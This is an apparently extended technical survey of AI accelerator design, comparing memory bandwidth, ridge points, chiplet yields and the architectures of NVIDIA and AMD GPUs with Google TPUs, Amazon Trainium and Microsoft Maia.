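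Network delay can also limit decode speed, because chips send each other many small messages and each has to arrive before the next step can start. Williams and colleagues argued that their model does account for memory latency, since a program that fails to fetch data ahead of time shows up as having less bandwidth, but that argument applies less well to these networks. Splitting each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers across chips usually takes two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.6 milliseconds to the 1.8 that eight H200s need to read the weights, lowering the limit from 550 tokens per second to about 290.

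The basic formula also leaves out uneven load. Williams and colleagues tested programs that spread evenly over all the cores. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the router may send one chip twice the average number of tokens, and the other chips have to wait for it.

### How far memory has fallen behind

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995, when they predicted that processors would outpace memory until memory alone set the speed of programs. Gholami and colleagues found that, over about 20 years, the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold every two years. The total increases were about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. They attribute more than a tenfold gain in arithmetic to the move from 32-bit to 16-bit number formats. Even with the format fixed at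 64 bits, Ma and Patterson found that the arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

They expect the gap to keep growing. Since 2022 that has depended on the number format:

| GPU | HBM bandwidth | Ridge point at 16 bits | Ridge point at 8 bits | Requests needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 591 | 295 |
| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 206 | 412 | 206 |
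| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 911 | 456 |

From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold. That was faster than 16-bit arithmetic throughput, which rose fourfold, but slower than 8-bit throughput, which rose almost ninefold. At 4 bits, Rubin's ridge point is about 1,820 operations per byte, which again takes 456 requests to reach because each byte holds two weights.

*Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus) reports that NVIDIA lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 terabytes per second but left its arithmetic rates unchanged. This raises the ridge points by about 15%. The company also cut the NVLink rate from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second.

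### Ma and Patterson's remedies

Ma and Patterson of Google argue that the usual design, with a very large compute die, many HBM stacks and high-bandwidth links, is wrong for decode. It provides more arithmetic capacity than decode can use, and HBM is getting more expensive. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Keeping the weights in SRAM would avoid HBM, but they consider SRAM too small for today's models. They propose four research directions instead.

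One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the way HBM stacks DRAM. They estimate that a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for HBM4, at the same read rate of about 1.6 terabytes per second. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it suits the fixed weights but not the KV cache. It would also do little for the single-user limit, because reading a full stack would take about a third of a second. The extra capacity is therefore most useful for mixtures of experts, which need only a fraction of their weights for each token.

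Two of the proposals bring arithmetic closer to memory. Processing-near-memory puts small processors on separate dies beside the memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. They estimate five to ten times for processors on the memory dies, but software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. They judge this too hard for large models in data centres.

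3D stacking goes further by placing compute and memory dies on top of each other. Adding compute to the bottom die of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but use a half to a third of the power. A new, wider connection could raise the bandwidth too. Stacked dies are hard to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the processors could run slowly and produce less heat.

The last proposal is to reduce network delay. Messages could pass through fewer switches, and the switches could add up partial sums on the way. More speculatively, a chip could reuse an old result when a message is late, if the model's answers remain good enough.

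Ma and Patterson give estimates, not measurements, for all four, and most would need new memory products. The memory industry has started on a smaller change. Patel and Singh report that HBM4 doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits and that suppliers are beginning to tailor the bottom die to each customer's chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that NVIDIA has announced its own bottom die, which the company says will provide 30% more bandwidth and use 15% less power than standard HBM4E, the successor to HBM4.

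## The case for programmable GPUs: Nvidia and AMD

NVIDIA and AMD argue that models change faster than chips do. A chip takes years to develop and then stays in service for several more, so designing it closely around one kind of model is risky. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the first transformer on eight P100s, GPUs that NVIDIA had announced a year earlier. In 2022, FlashAttention sped up attention on GPUs that customers already owned, because it changed only the software. AMD's white paper on its latest design gives two newer examples: mixtures of experts, which changed the usual balance between arithmetic and memory traffic, and models that handle images, sound and video as well as text.

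The rest of the argument is commercial. A chip that suits every customer sells in large numbers, and the sales pay for the next one. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, and company-wide operating expenses of $9.2 billion. IT-Online quotes Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and then its chief executive, on the company's "annual cadence" of new generations. If NVIDIA keeps that pace, a specialised chip that takes three years to develop has to compete with GPUs three generations newer than those on sale when work began.

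History only partly supports the point about flexibility, because TPUs could handle transformers too. Google trained BERT, one of the most influential early transformers, on TPUs in 2018.

### Threads, warps and waiting

A GPU programmer writes instructions for a single thread, which might compute one element of a result, and then launches thousands of copies. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors. Blocks can run in any order, so the same program can use the 56 multiprocessors of a P100 or the 224 of a Rubin.

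A multiprocessor runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. All the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction on different data, so the chip fetches and decodes it once for 32 calculations. But if some threads take one branch of a program and the rest take another, the warp runs both branches in turn, and the threads that don't need a branch sit idle while it runs. AMD's newest data-centre GPU, the MI455X, uses groups of 32 instead of the 64 in its earlier ones, partly to reduce this waste. If each thread has a 1% chance of needing some rare branch, 47% of groups of 64 have to run it, but only 28% of groups of 32.

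Reading a number from HBM takes hundreds of clock cycles. A CPU uses large caches and predictions of what it will need to avoid such waits. When a warp has to wait for data, a GPU runs another one. Each multiprocessor has four schedulers, and in every cycle each scheduler picks a warp that is ready to run. Switching takes no time because the registers of all the warps stay on the chip.

Suppose a warp runs 40 instructions and then waits 600 cycles for data. On its own, it would keep its scheduler busy for 40 of every 640 cycles, or 6% of the time. Sixteen such warps fill all 640 cycles. If the program runs only 10 instructions between reads, the same 16 warps fill 160 of every 610 cycles, and the scheduler is idle for three quarters of the time.

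This method needs a lot of register space. The MI455X has 256 processors, AMD's equivalent of multiprocessors, and each has four vector units with 128 kilobytes of registers apiece, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026), an analysis by the chip design website Chips and Cheese. One unit can hold 16 groups of threads if each thread uses no more than 64 registers. It can hold only four groups if a program needs 256 registers per thread, and at the maximum of 1,024 it holds a single group and has no other to switch to. Across the chip, the vector registers total 128 megabytes, two thirds the size of its largest cache.

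Faster memory has made it harder to hide delays by having many threads wait on reads. To use its full bandwidth, a chip must keep an amount of data in transit equal to its bandwidth multiplied by the latency. If a read takes 500 nanoseconds, NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 needs 450 kilobytes in transit, or 5.6 kilobytes for each of its 80 multiprocessors. Rubin needs 9.6 megabytes, or 43 kilobytes for each multiprocessor. Ordinary loads tie up a register for every number in transit, so NVIDIA added a way to copy data into shared memory in the background without passing through registers.

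### From Kepler to Rubin

Nvidia designed Kepler (2012) mainly for power efficiency, with many more arithmetic units than the previous generation running at a lower clock speed. Kepler could also take work from the host CPU through 32 queues instead of one, so that small jobs did not leave most of the chip idle. It used the same type of memory as gaming cards, and a K40 could read 288 gigabytes per second. Maxwell (2014) used the same manufacturing process, and its M40 had no more memory bandwidth than the K40. Nvidia increased its arithmetic performance partly by removing most of the circuitry for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but neural networks do not.

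In Pascal (2016), HBM raised the P100's memory bandwidth to 732 gigabytes per second, two and a half times that of the M40. NVLink gave the P100 160 gigabytes per second to other GPUs, counting both directions, compared with 32 over the standard connection. Volta (2017) added tensor cores, which raised the peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic almost sixfold. Memory bandwidth rose by only 23%, so the ridge point went from 29 to 139 operations per byte, and many programs that had been limited by arithmetic were now limited by memory bandwidth.

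NVIDIA responded with Ampere (2020), which had more bandwidth and enlarged the shared cache from 6 to 40 megabytes. Ampere also introduced an instruction for copying data in the background, but threads still had to calculate the address of each piece. By Hopper (2022), the tensor cores were so fast that calculating addresses slowed them down, so NVIDIA moved that work to the dedicated copying unit. Hopper also introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

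The next limit was die size. Hopper's die measured 814 square millimetres, close to the reticle limit, so for Blackwell (2024) NVIDIA joined two dies with a link of 10 terabytes per second. It also extended NVLink to connect 72 GPUs instead of the usual eight. With Rubin (2026), NVIDIA focused on memory again. HBM4 gives Rubin 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, while its 16-bit arithmetic is only 1.8 times as fast.

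Nvidia's "annual cadence" describes its new products more accurately than its new architectures. Volta followed Pascal after only a year, but the other architectures came two or three years apart. The products in between, such as the H200 and B300, kept the same basic design and mainly added memory.

### Dense figures and what is shipping

The rates below are dense rates in trillions of operations per second. The 8-bit and 4-bit rates are for floating-point formats only. The MI355X rates follow from AMD's statement that the MI455X is four times as fast at 8 and 4 bits and twice as fast at 16 bits.

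| GPU | Year | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA K40 (Kepler) | 2013 | 4.3 (32-bit) | – | – | 12 GB | 0.29 TB/s |
| NVIDIA P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 21 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s |
| NVIDIA V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s |
| NVIDIA A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 312 | – | – | 40 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
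| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 2,600 | – | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5,030 | 20,100 | 40,300 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |

Headline figures are often sparse rates, which are higher than dense ones. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference and 35,000 for training; according to a footnote, the first figure is sparse and the second dense. The 40,300 figure for AMD's MI455X is dense, as ServeTheHome confirms. Comparing 50,000 with 40,300 makes Rubin look 24% faster, but its dense rate is 13% lower. AMD has also advertised a sparse rate, listing the MI300X at 5,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its product brief.

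Nvidia and AMD are both shipping their newest chips. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that its Rubin racks had shipped, and they brought in $20 billion that quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts the MI455X had begun shipping in volume in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online.

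AMD says its chip is also faster in practice. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AMD measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 and claims up to 30% more throughput than NVIDIA's published result for Rubin. AMD followed the rules of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but ran the test in its own laboratory and did not submit the result. The test measured total output without accounting for how long each user would wait. A 30% lead is larger than the MI455X's advantage in arithmetic (15%) or bandwidth (21%). The difference could come from the chip's 50% larger memory, which allows bigger batches, or from the choice of number format or software.

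Even so, AMD has designed a chip with specifications comparable to NVIDIA's while selling far fewer chips, which weakens the argument from volume. AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter was $8.5 billion, about 8% of NVIDIA's, and that figure includes server CPUs. Sales volume may matter more for software.

### AMD's stacked dies

AMD divides its GPUs into many more pieces than NVIDIA does. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 3 Compute Architecture* (2023) traces the approach to AMD's CPUs, where chiplets had been a cheap way to add cores. The MI300X stacks eight small compute dies on four input/output dies, which contain the cache and the connections to memory and to other chips. According to TechInsights' *AMD MI300 Family Adopts 3D Packaging*, the compute dies are made on a 5 nm process and the input/output dies on an older 6 nm process. AMD could therefore pay for the newer process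 only where it helped most. It could also reuse parts in a sister product, the MI300A, which replaces two of the eight compute dies with three CPU dies.

All eight compute dies share a 256-megabyte cache. It can deliver up to 17 terabytes per second, according to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal*, which is about three times the rate of the HBM. When several compute dies need the same weights, the first reads them from HBM, and the others can read them from the cache if the weights are still there.

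In the later MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, AMD used two input/output dies instead of four to improve latency and efficiency. The MI455X still has eight compute dies, now made on a 2 nm process. They sit on two dies that hold the cache and internal connections, and two separate dies handle traffic to the outside. The package also has twelve stacks of HBM4, for a total of 24 parts, counting each stack as one.

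The MI455X is part of AMD's MI400 series. In November 2026 AMD added a cheaper version, the MI450X, with eight memory stacks and 288 gigabytes. Peddie lists its memory bandwidth as 23.3 terabytes per second, the same as the MI455X's. To reach that, each stack would have to be 50% faster than those on the MI455X and about 21% faster than those on Rubin, which also has eight, so the figure will need checking once the chip is on sale. A third version, the MI430X, is for scientific computing and should be available in 2027.

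### The yield argument

The usual reason for splitting a chip is that small dies waste less silicon. If defects fall on the wafer at random and a single defect ruins a die, the share of dies that work is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The first half of the table compares one die of 800 square millimetres with eight dies of 100 square millimetres, at a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The second half repeats the calculation for 0.3 defects per square centimetre, which a new process might have.

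| | One large die | Eight small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per die at 0.1 defects per cm² | 45% | 90% |
| Silicon used per working chip | 1,780 mm² | 880 mm² |
| Yield per die at 0.3 defects per cm² | 9% | 74% |
| Silicon used per working chip | 8,820 mm² | 1,080 mm² |

Splitting the die cuts the silicon needed by half in the first case and by almost 90% in the second. The gain depends on testing the small dies before assembly. If a manufacturer assembled eight untested dies, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.905 to the eighth power, or 45%, the same as for the large die. With testing, a defect wastes 100 square millimetres of silicon instead of 800.

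The formula overstates the large die's disadvantage, because GPUs consist of many identical units and designers include spares. Hopper's die has 144 multiprocessors, and NVIDIA enables 132 of them in its fastest H100. AMD also disables two of the 40 compute units on each MI300X compute die "for yield management", and two of the 34 processors on each MI455X compute die.

Suppose that spares can replace any defective unit in 80% of the area and a defect in the remaining 20% is fatal. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is exp(−0.16), or 85%, for the large die and exp(−0.02), or 98%, for each small die. Each working chip then uses 940 square millimetres of silicon with the large die and 816 with the small ones, so splitting saves 13% instead of half. Yield alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to split a mature design. It matters more on a new process with many defects, and AMD's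 compute dies use the newest process.

Splitting Blackwell into two dies doesn't reduce waste much compared with Hopper, because each die is close to the reticle limit.

### What splitting costs

Each extra part adds another step that can go wrong in assembly. If every part has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, a package of 24 parts works 79% of the time and a package of 12, like Rubin's, works 89% of the time. At 99.9%, the figures are 98% and 99%. A failure late in the process is expensive because the package already contains good compute dies and HBM, so the saving in silicon can disappear unless assembly is very reliable.

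The links between dies also take up area and use power, and data crosses them more slowly than it moves within a die. On the MI300X, each compute die connects to the die beneath it at 2.1 terabytes per second. Wccftech puts the bandwidth between the two halves of the package at 4.8 terabytes per second, well below the 17 that the cache can supply.

On the MI455X, the link between the two cache dies carries about 14 terabytes per second, counting both directions, while each die's own cache supplies 27 terabytes per second. If data is spread evenly over the memory stacks, half of what each side reads from HBM comes from the other side. When HBM runs at full speed, these reads use about 11.7 terabytes per second, or 83% of the link's capacity, which leaves little for other traffic.

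A read from the far side also takes longer. Switching to other warps can hide the extra delay, but a program with large tiles has few warps to switch between. Operators can avoid some of these crossings by dividing an MI455X into two, four or eight partitions, each with its own compute dies and share of the memory. The smallest partition has 54 gigabytes, which is too little for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight, but a quarter-chip partition has enough.

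AMD has also reduced cache sharing. In the MI300 and MI350 series, a processor could use cache on any of the lower dies. The MI455X restricts each processor to the 96 megabytes on its own side, as Chips and Cheese explains. Weights that both sides need are stored twice, so the advertised 192 megabytes can hold only 96 megabytes of them. In return, the chip no longer has to flush its caches between programs to keep the compute dies consistent, and operations in which several processors update the same number run better.

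### What generality costs

Critics of GPUs argue that general-purpose hardware takes up area and power that a specialised chip could use for matrix arithmetic. Schedulers, vector units, 64-bit arithmetic and large register files support programs that a company serving language models may never run. The MI455X also has four video decoders and 40 units for decoding JPEG images, which are useful for models that take pictures as input but not for models that handle only text.

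AMD's products suggest that one kind of generality, fast 64-bit arithmetic, greatly reduces a chip's speed at lower precision. The MI430X and MI455X belong to the same generation and have the same 432 gigabytes of memory. The MI430X can do up to 288 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, compared with 5 trillion for the MI455X. At 4 bits, it reaches 9,200 trillion, less than a quarter of the MI455X's rate. The two chips may differ in other ways, so 64-bit arithmetic need not account for the whole gap. But AMD (2024) rated the MI300X, its main AI chip three years ago, at 163 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second, so the company has since almost eliminated this function from its main AI chip. It now sells scientists a separate chip instead of offering one chip for everyone.

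NVIDIA replies that a modern GPU already does most of its arithmetic in matrix engines, which it calls tensor cores. Rubin's vector units can do 130 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, while its tensor cores can do 4,000 trillion at 16 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. Since the P100, the vector rate has grown about twelvefold and the peak 16-bit rate about 190-fold, so most of the improvement in NVIDIA's GPUs has come from their most specialised part. Bill Dally's estimate of about 11% for instruction overhead also supports NVIDIA's argument.

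That reply is fairly convincing about instruction energy but less convincing about area. Peak rates don't measure how much of a die the tensor cores occupy, and the MI455X's 128 megabytes of vector registers take up space whatever the chip is running. But matrix programs use those registers to hold tiles, and a specialised chip would also need somewhere to keep that data.

The GPU's flexibility gives it the greatest advantage on models that use matrix multiplication heavily but surround it with unusual steps. A new model that still consists mostly of matrix multiplications will run well on a GPU, but probably on a TPU too. If a new kind of model could not use the tensor cores at all, Rubin could still run it, but only at about 3% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

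NVIDIA and AMD are themselves investing in less general chips. NVIDIA (2026) added Groq's inference chips to the Rubin platform in March. *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (James) reports 256 in each rack. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, which develops specialised inference chips, and expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026.

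## The case for cloud companies' own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy GPUs in large numbers, and each also designs chips to replace some of them. They argue that NVIDIA has to build for every customer, while a cloud company can see from its own data centres what its chips will run. It can leave out the graphics circuits, the large caches and the hardware that schedules instructions at run time. A compiler plans the work in advance instead, which frees silicon for matrix engines, memory and links between chips. The company also controls the software, so it can change the instruction set in every generation and recompile its programs.

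### Memory that the compiler manages

Most of these chips share the TPU's basic layout, in which a scalar unit directs the matrix engines and vector units. Google puts two large cores on each training TPU and Amazon puts eight on Trainium3, while Microsoft's Maia has many small tiles. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) defends Google's choice by citing the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, who said he would rather plough a field with two strong oxen than 1,024 chickens. Large blocks of work are simpler to program than thousands of small ones.

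The chips differ most from GPUs in their on-chip memory. A cache keeps copies of recently used data in case the program needs them again. The hardware chooses what to keep and has to check at every read whether the cache holds the data. A neural network's reads are mostly predictable, because a layer usually reads the same weights in the same order every time. TPUs therefore have plain SRAM, and the compiler decides when to copy in each block of data and when to overwrite it. A direct memory access (DMA) unit copies the data in the background and sets a flag when it arrives. The program waits for that flag before using the data.

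A layer with 8,192 by 8,192 two-byte weights takes up 134 megabytes. On Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, that would fill the entire vector memory, the main on-chip store. The compiler could instead cut the weights into 16 tiles and fetch each tile while the matrix units work on the previous one. At 7.3 terabytes per second, each fetch takes 1.15 microseconds. With a batch of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic for one tile takes 3.6 microseconds, so the next tile arrives in time and the fetch causes no delay. With 100 tokens, the arithmetic takes only 0.36 microseconds, and the matrix units wait about 0.8 microseconds for every tile because planning the fetches ahead doesn't increase memory bandwidth.

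This approach depends heavily on the compiler. For its first 18 months in service, the first TPU used all 24 mebibytes of its main buffer. Google then improved the software that allocates the buffer, and the largest of its six main applications needed only 14 mebibytes. Planning is harder when memory addresses depend on the data, as they do when a mixture-of-experts router picks an expert. Google handles irregular reads in a separate unit, the SparseCore, and Amazon extended Trainium3's instruction set to handle branches and matrices of varying size.

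GPUs have moved in the same direction. NVIDIA's tile-copying unit and tensor memory also rely on software to place the data, but NVIDIA has kept the caches for programs whose memory reads can't be planned in advance.

### The first TPU against a CPU and a GPU

Google had discussed putting GPUs or custom chips in its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare CPUs. In 2013, however, it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. Google then designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, according to a 2017 paper by Jouppi and colleagues. The chip ran only models that had already been trained, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

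They compared it with the chips that Google was using in the same data centres, an Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80, a card with two GPU dies. The figures are for one die:

| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | 662 mm² | 561 mm² | at most half of Haswell's |
| TDP | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
| Peak rate, floating point | 1.3 trillion/s | 2.8 trillion/s | – |
| Peak rate, 8-bit integers | 2.6 trillion/s | – | 92 trillion/s |
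| On-chip memory | 51 MiB | 8 MiB | 28 MiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |

The test used six applications that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each application, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. It was 60 times as fast as the GPU on one application but no faster on another, a language network with 34 million weights.

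Response time explains part of the TPU's lead over the GPU. The developers of one application required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU had to work in batches of 16, which gave 13,461 answers per second, 37% of what it could do without the limit. The TPU met the limit with batches of 200 and gave 225,000 answers per second, 80% of its maximum. Jouppi and colleagues attribute this difference to the features they left out of the TPU. Caches, branch prediction and multithreading speed up the average case but make the time for any one request less predictable.

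The TPU was limited by slow memory. To run at full speed, it needed to do about 1,350 multiply-adds, or 2,700 operations, for every byte of weights it read, and four of the six applications fell far short of that. On average, the matrix unit was active in only 28% of cycles. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a version with the K80's type of memory and found it would have been 3.2 times as fast, including the time spent communicating with the host. They had left out the faster memory because of the 15-month schedule.

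The comparison also favoured the TPU for reasons unrelated to its lack of caches. The K80 used NVIDIA's Kepler design from 2012 and calculated with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while the TPU used 8-bit integers, which need far less energy and chip area. Google also turned off the K80's higher clock speeds, which would have required more power and cooling in its servers. NVIDIA soon added fast 8-bit arithmetic to its GPUs. Its P40, from 2016, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half the TPU's rate, and had ten times the TPU's memory bandwidth. The TPU's 15-fold lead was real for Google at the time, but much of it came from choices that a GPU designer could copy.

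### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

In late 2014, while the first TPU was in manufacturing, Google's engineers realised that a shortage of training capacity was holding back new models. Jouppi (2025) writes in *Architectures for the AI Era* that people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build. To avoid inventing more than it had to, the team started from an ordinary vector processor and added matrix units. Compiler techniques for vector processors had existed for decades.

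| TPU | Year | 16-bit operations per second | HBM | Bandwidth | Ridge point | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 trillion | 16 GiB | 0.7 TB/s | 66 | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 trillion | 32 GiB | 0.9 TB/s | 137 | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 trillion | 32 GiB | 1.2 TB/s | 229 | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 trillion | 96 GiB | 2.8 TB/s | 166 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 trillion | 192 GiB | 7.3 TB/s | 316 | 9,216 |

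TPU v2 addressed the first chip's memory problem by switching to HBM, which raised bandwidth about 20-fold. It used a 16-bit number format called BF16, which covers the same range as the 32-bit numbers that Google's models already used, so a model could train on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs with the same results. Four links connected each chip directly to other TPUs. Google arranged 256 chips in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, and called the machine a pod. According to Jouppi, these links are 50 times as fast as Ethernet and cost a tenth as much.

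TPU v3 was a modest revision, because most of the team was still busy getting v2 to work. The engineers rearranged the chip to fit a second matrix unit into each core, doubled the memory and introduced liquid cooling. With v4 they doubled the number of matrix units again and extended the grid to three dimensions. They also added optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between racks so that a job can avoid a failed rack, and 128 megabytes of on-chip memory shared by the two cores. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) credits this memory with cutting power by an average of 22%.

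TPU v5p has the same number and size of arrays as v4. Its arithmetic is two thirds faster, which implies that the clock rate rose from about 1.05 to 1.75 gigahertz. Google improved the memory more, tripling its capacity and more than doubling its bandwidth, so the ridge point fell.

Ironwood has two compute dies, larger arrays and much faster 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Google's 2026 paper lists four 256 by 256 arrays for 16-bit numbers. With that many arrays, the chip would have to run at 4.4 gigahertz to reach its stated 16-bit peak. That is twice the clock rate implied by the 8-bit figures, so the chip probably has more cells than the paper lists. Each array has a spare row to improve yield.

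Jouppi and colleagues calculate that a pod's peak performance grew 3,600-fold from v2 to Ironwood, but they compare 16-bit operations on v2 with 8-bit operations on Ironwood. With 16-bit operations on both, the increase is about 1,800-fold, because each chip is 50 times as fast and each pod has 36 times as many chips.

Ironwood's specifications are close to those of NVIDIA's B200 from the year before, with slightly more memory and 16-bit arithmetic throughput and slightly less bandwidth. TPUs no longer have the large advantage in peak arithmetic that the first one had, so any advantage per chip now has to come from price, power or the share of peak throughput that programs reach.

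The machines built around the two chips differ much more. NVLink joins 72 B200s, while Google's links join 9,216 Ironwoods without routing every message through separate switches. Google's torus works well when chips exchange data mainly with their neighbours, as they can in much of training. Each Ironwood can send 600 gigabytes per second over its six links. But if every chip in a full pod sent data to the opposite half, the links across the middle would carry only about 17 gigabytes per second for each sender. Mixtures of experts spread over many chips require this kind of traffic, so their developers have to keep the experts close together.

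Ironwood is the newest TPU that customers can rent. In 2026, Google Cloud announced four eighth-generation systems for different kinds of training and inference, but it still lists all of them as "coming soon".

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon also started with inference, putting its Inferentia chip into service in 2019. Trainium1, a training chip, followed in 2022 but was too small for large language models. It had two cores, 32 gibibytes of memory and 0.82 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so storing the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-weight model took five chips. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, so training the same model needs 1.1 terabytes before intermediate results. That is twice the memory of a 16-chip Trainium1 server, so training had to run across several servers, over a slower network than the one inside each server. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that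 weak hardware and poor software had kept Trainium1 from being competitive for large language models.

With Trainium2, Amazon raised the number of cores to eight, tripled the memory and joined up to 64 chips with fast links. It then changed the balance for Trainium3, as the comparison in AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* makes clear:

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 671 trillion |
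| 8-bit operations per second | 1,299 trillion | 2,517 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | – | 2,517 trillion |
| On-chip memory | 224 MiB | 256 MiB |
| HBM | 96 GiB | 144 GiB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 1.28 TB/s | 2.56 TB/s |

Each of Trainium3's eight main cores has 32 mebibytes of SRAM. The DMA engines can move 4.9 terabytes per second, which matches the HBM's bandwidth, and can do simple calculations on the data as they move it. The chip also has 16 small cores that manage how chips share or add up their results, so the main cores can continue with the arithmetic.

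Amazon left the 16-bit rate almost unchanged and improved 8-bit arithmetic, memory and links instead. The ridge point at 16 bits fell from 230 to 137 operations per byte. Four-bit numbers do not speed up arithmetic on Trainium3, although they still halve the data the chip reads. AWS also gives a 16-bit rate of 2,517 trillion operations per second, but that is the sparse rate.

At 16 bits, Trainium3 has only 30% of a B200's arithmetic rate but 61% of its memory bandwidth, which matters more in decode. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300 on InferenceX, an inference benchmark. This is good evidence that Amazon has fixed the problems of Trainium1, though the GB300 is a Blackwell chip and NVIDIA is now shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to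 companies outside its own cloud in 2027.

Inferentia no longer has a separate role. Inferentia2, from 2023, used the same kind of core as Trainium1, and Amazon's newer inference hardware carries the Trainium name. The latest example is Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps data in SRAM during decode. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as available in a limited preview.

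Amazon has also raised its targets for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. It now promises ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth, up from six and four times a year ago, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Memory capacity will only double. If Amazon meets these targets, the ridge point will also double, and programs will need larger batches to use the extra arithmetic.

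### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft designed Maia 200 specifically for inference. It has 216 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second, close to Ironwood's figures, and 272 megabytes of on-chip SRAM. Dighe and Levin (2026) explain in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* that each tile has its own SRAM and each cluster of tiles shares a larger store. Software controls both levels, so a programmer can keep the keys and values for attention next to the matrix unit instead of relying on a cache to retain them.

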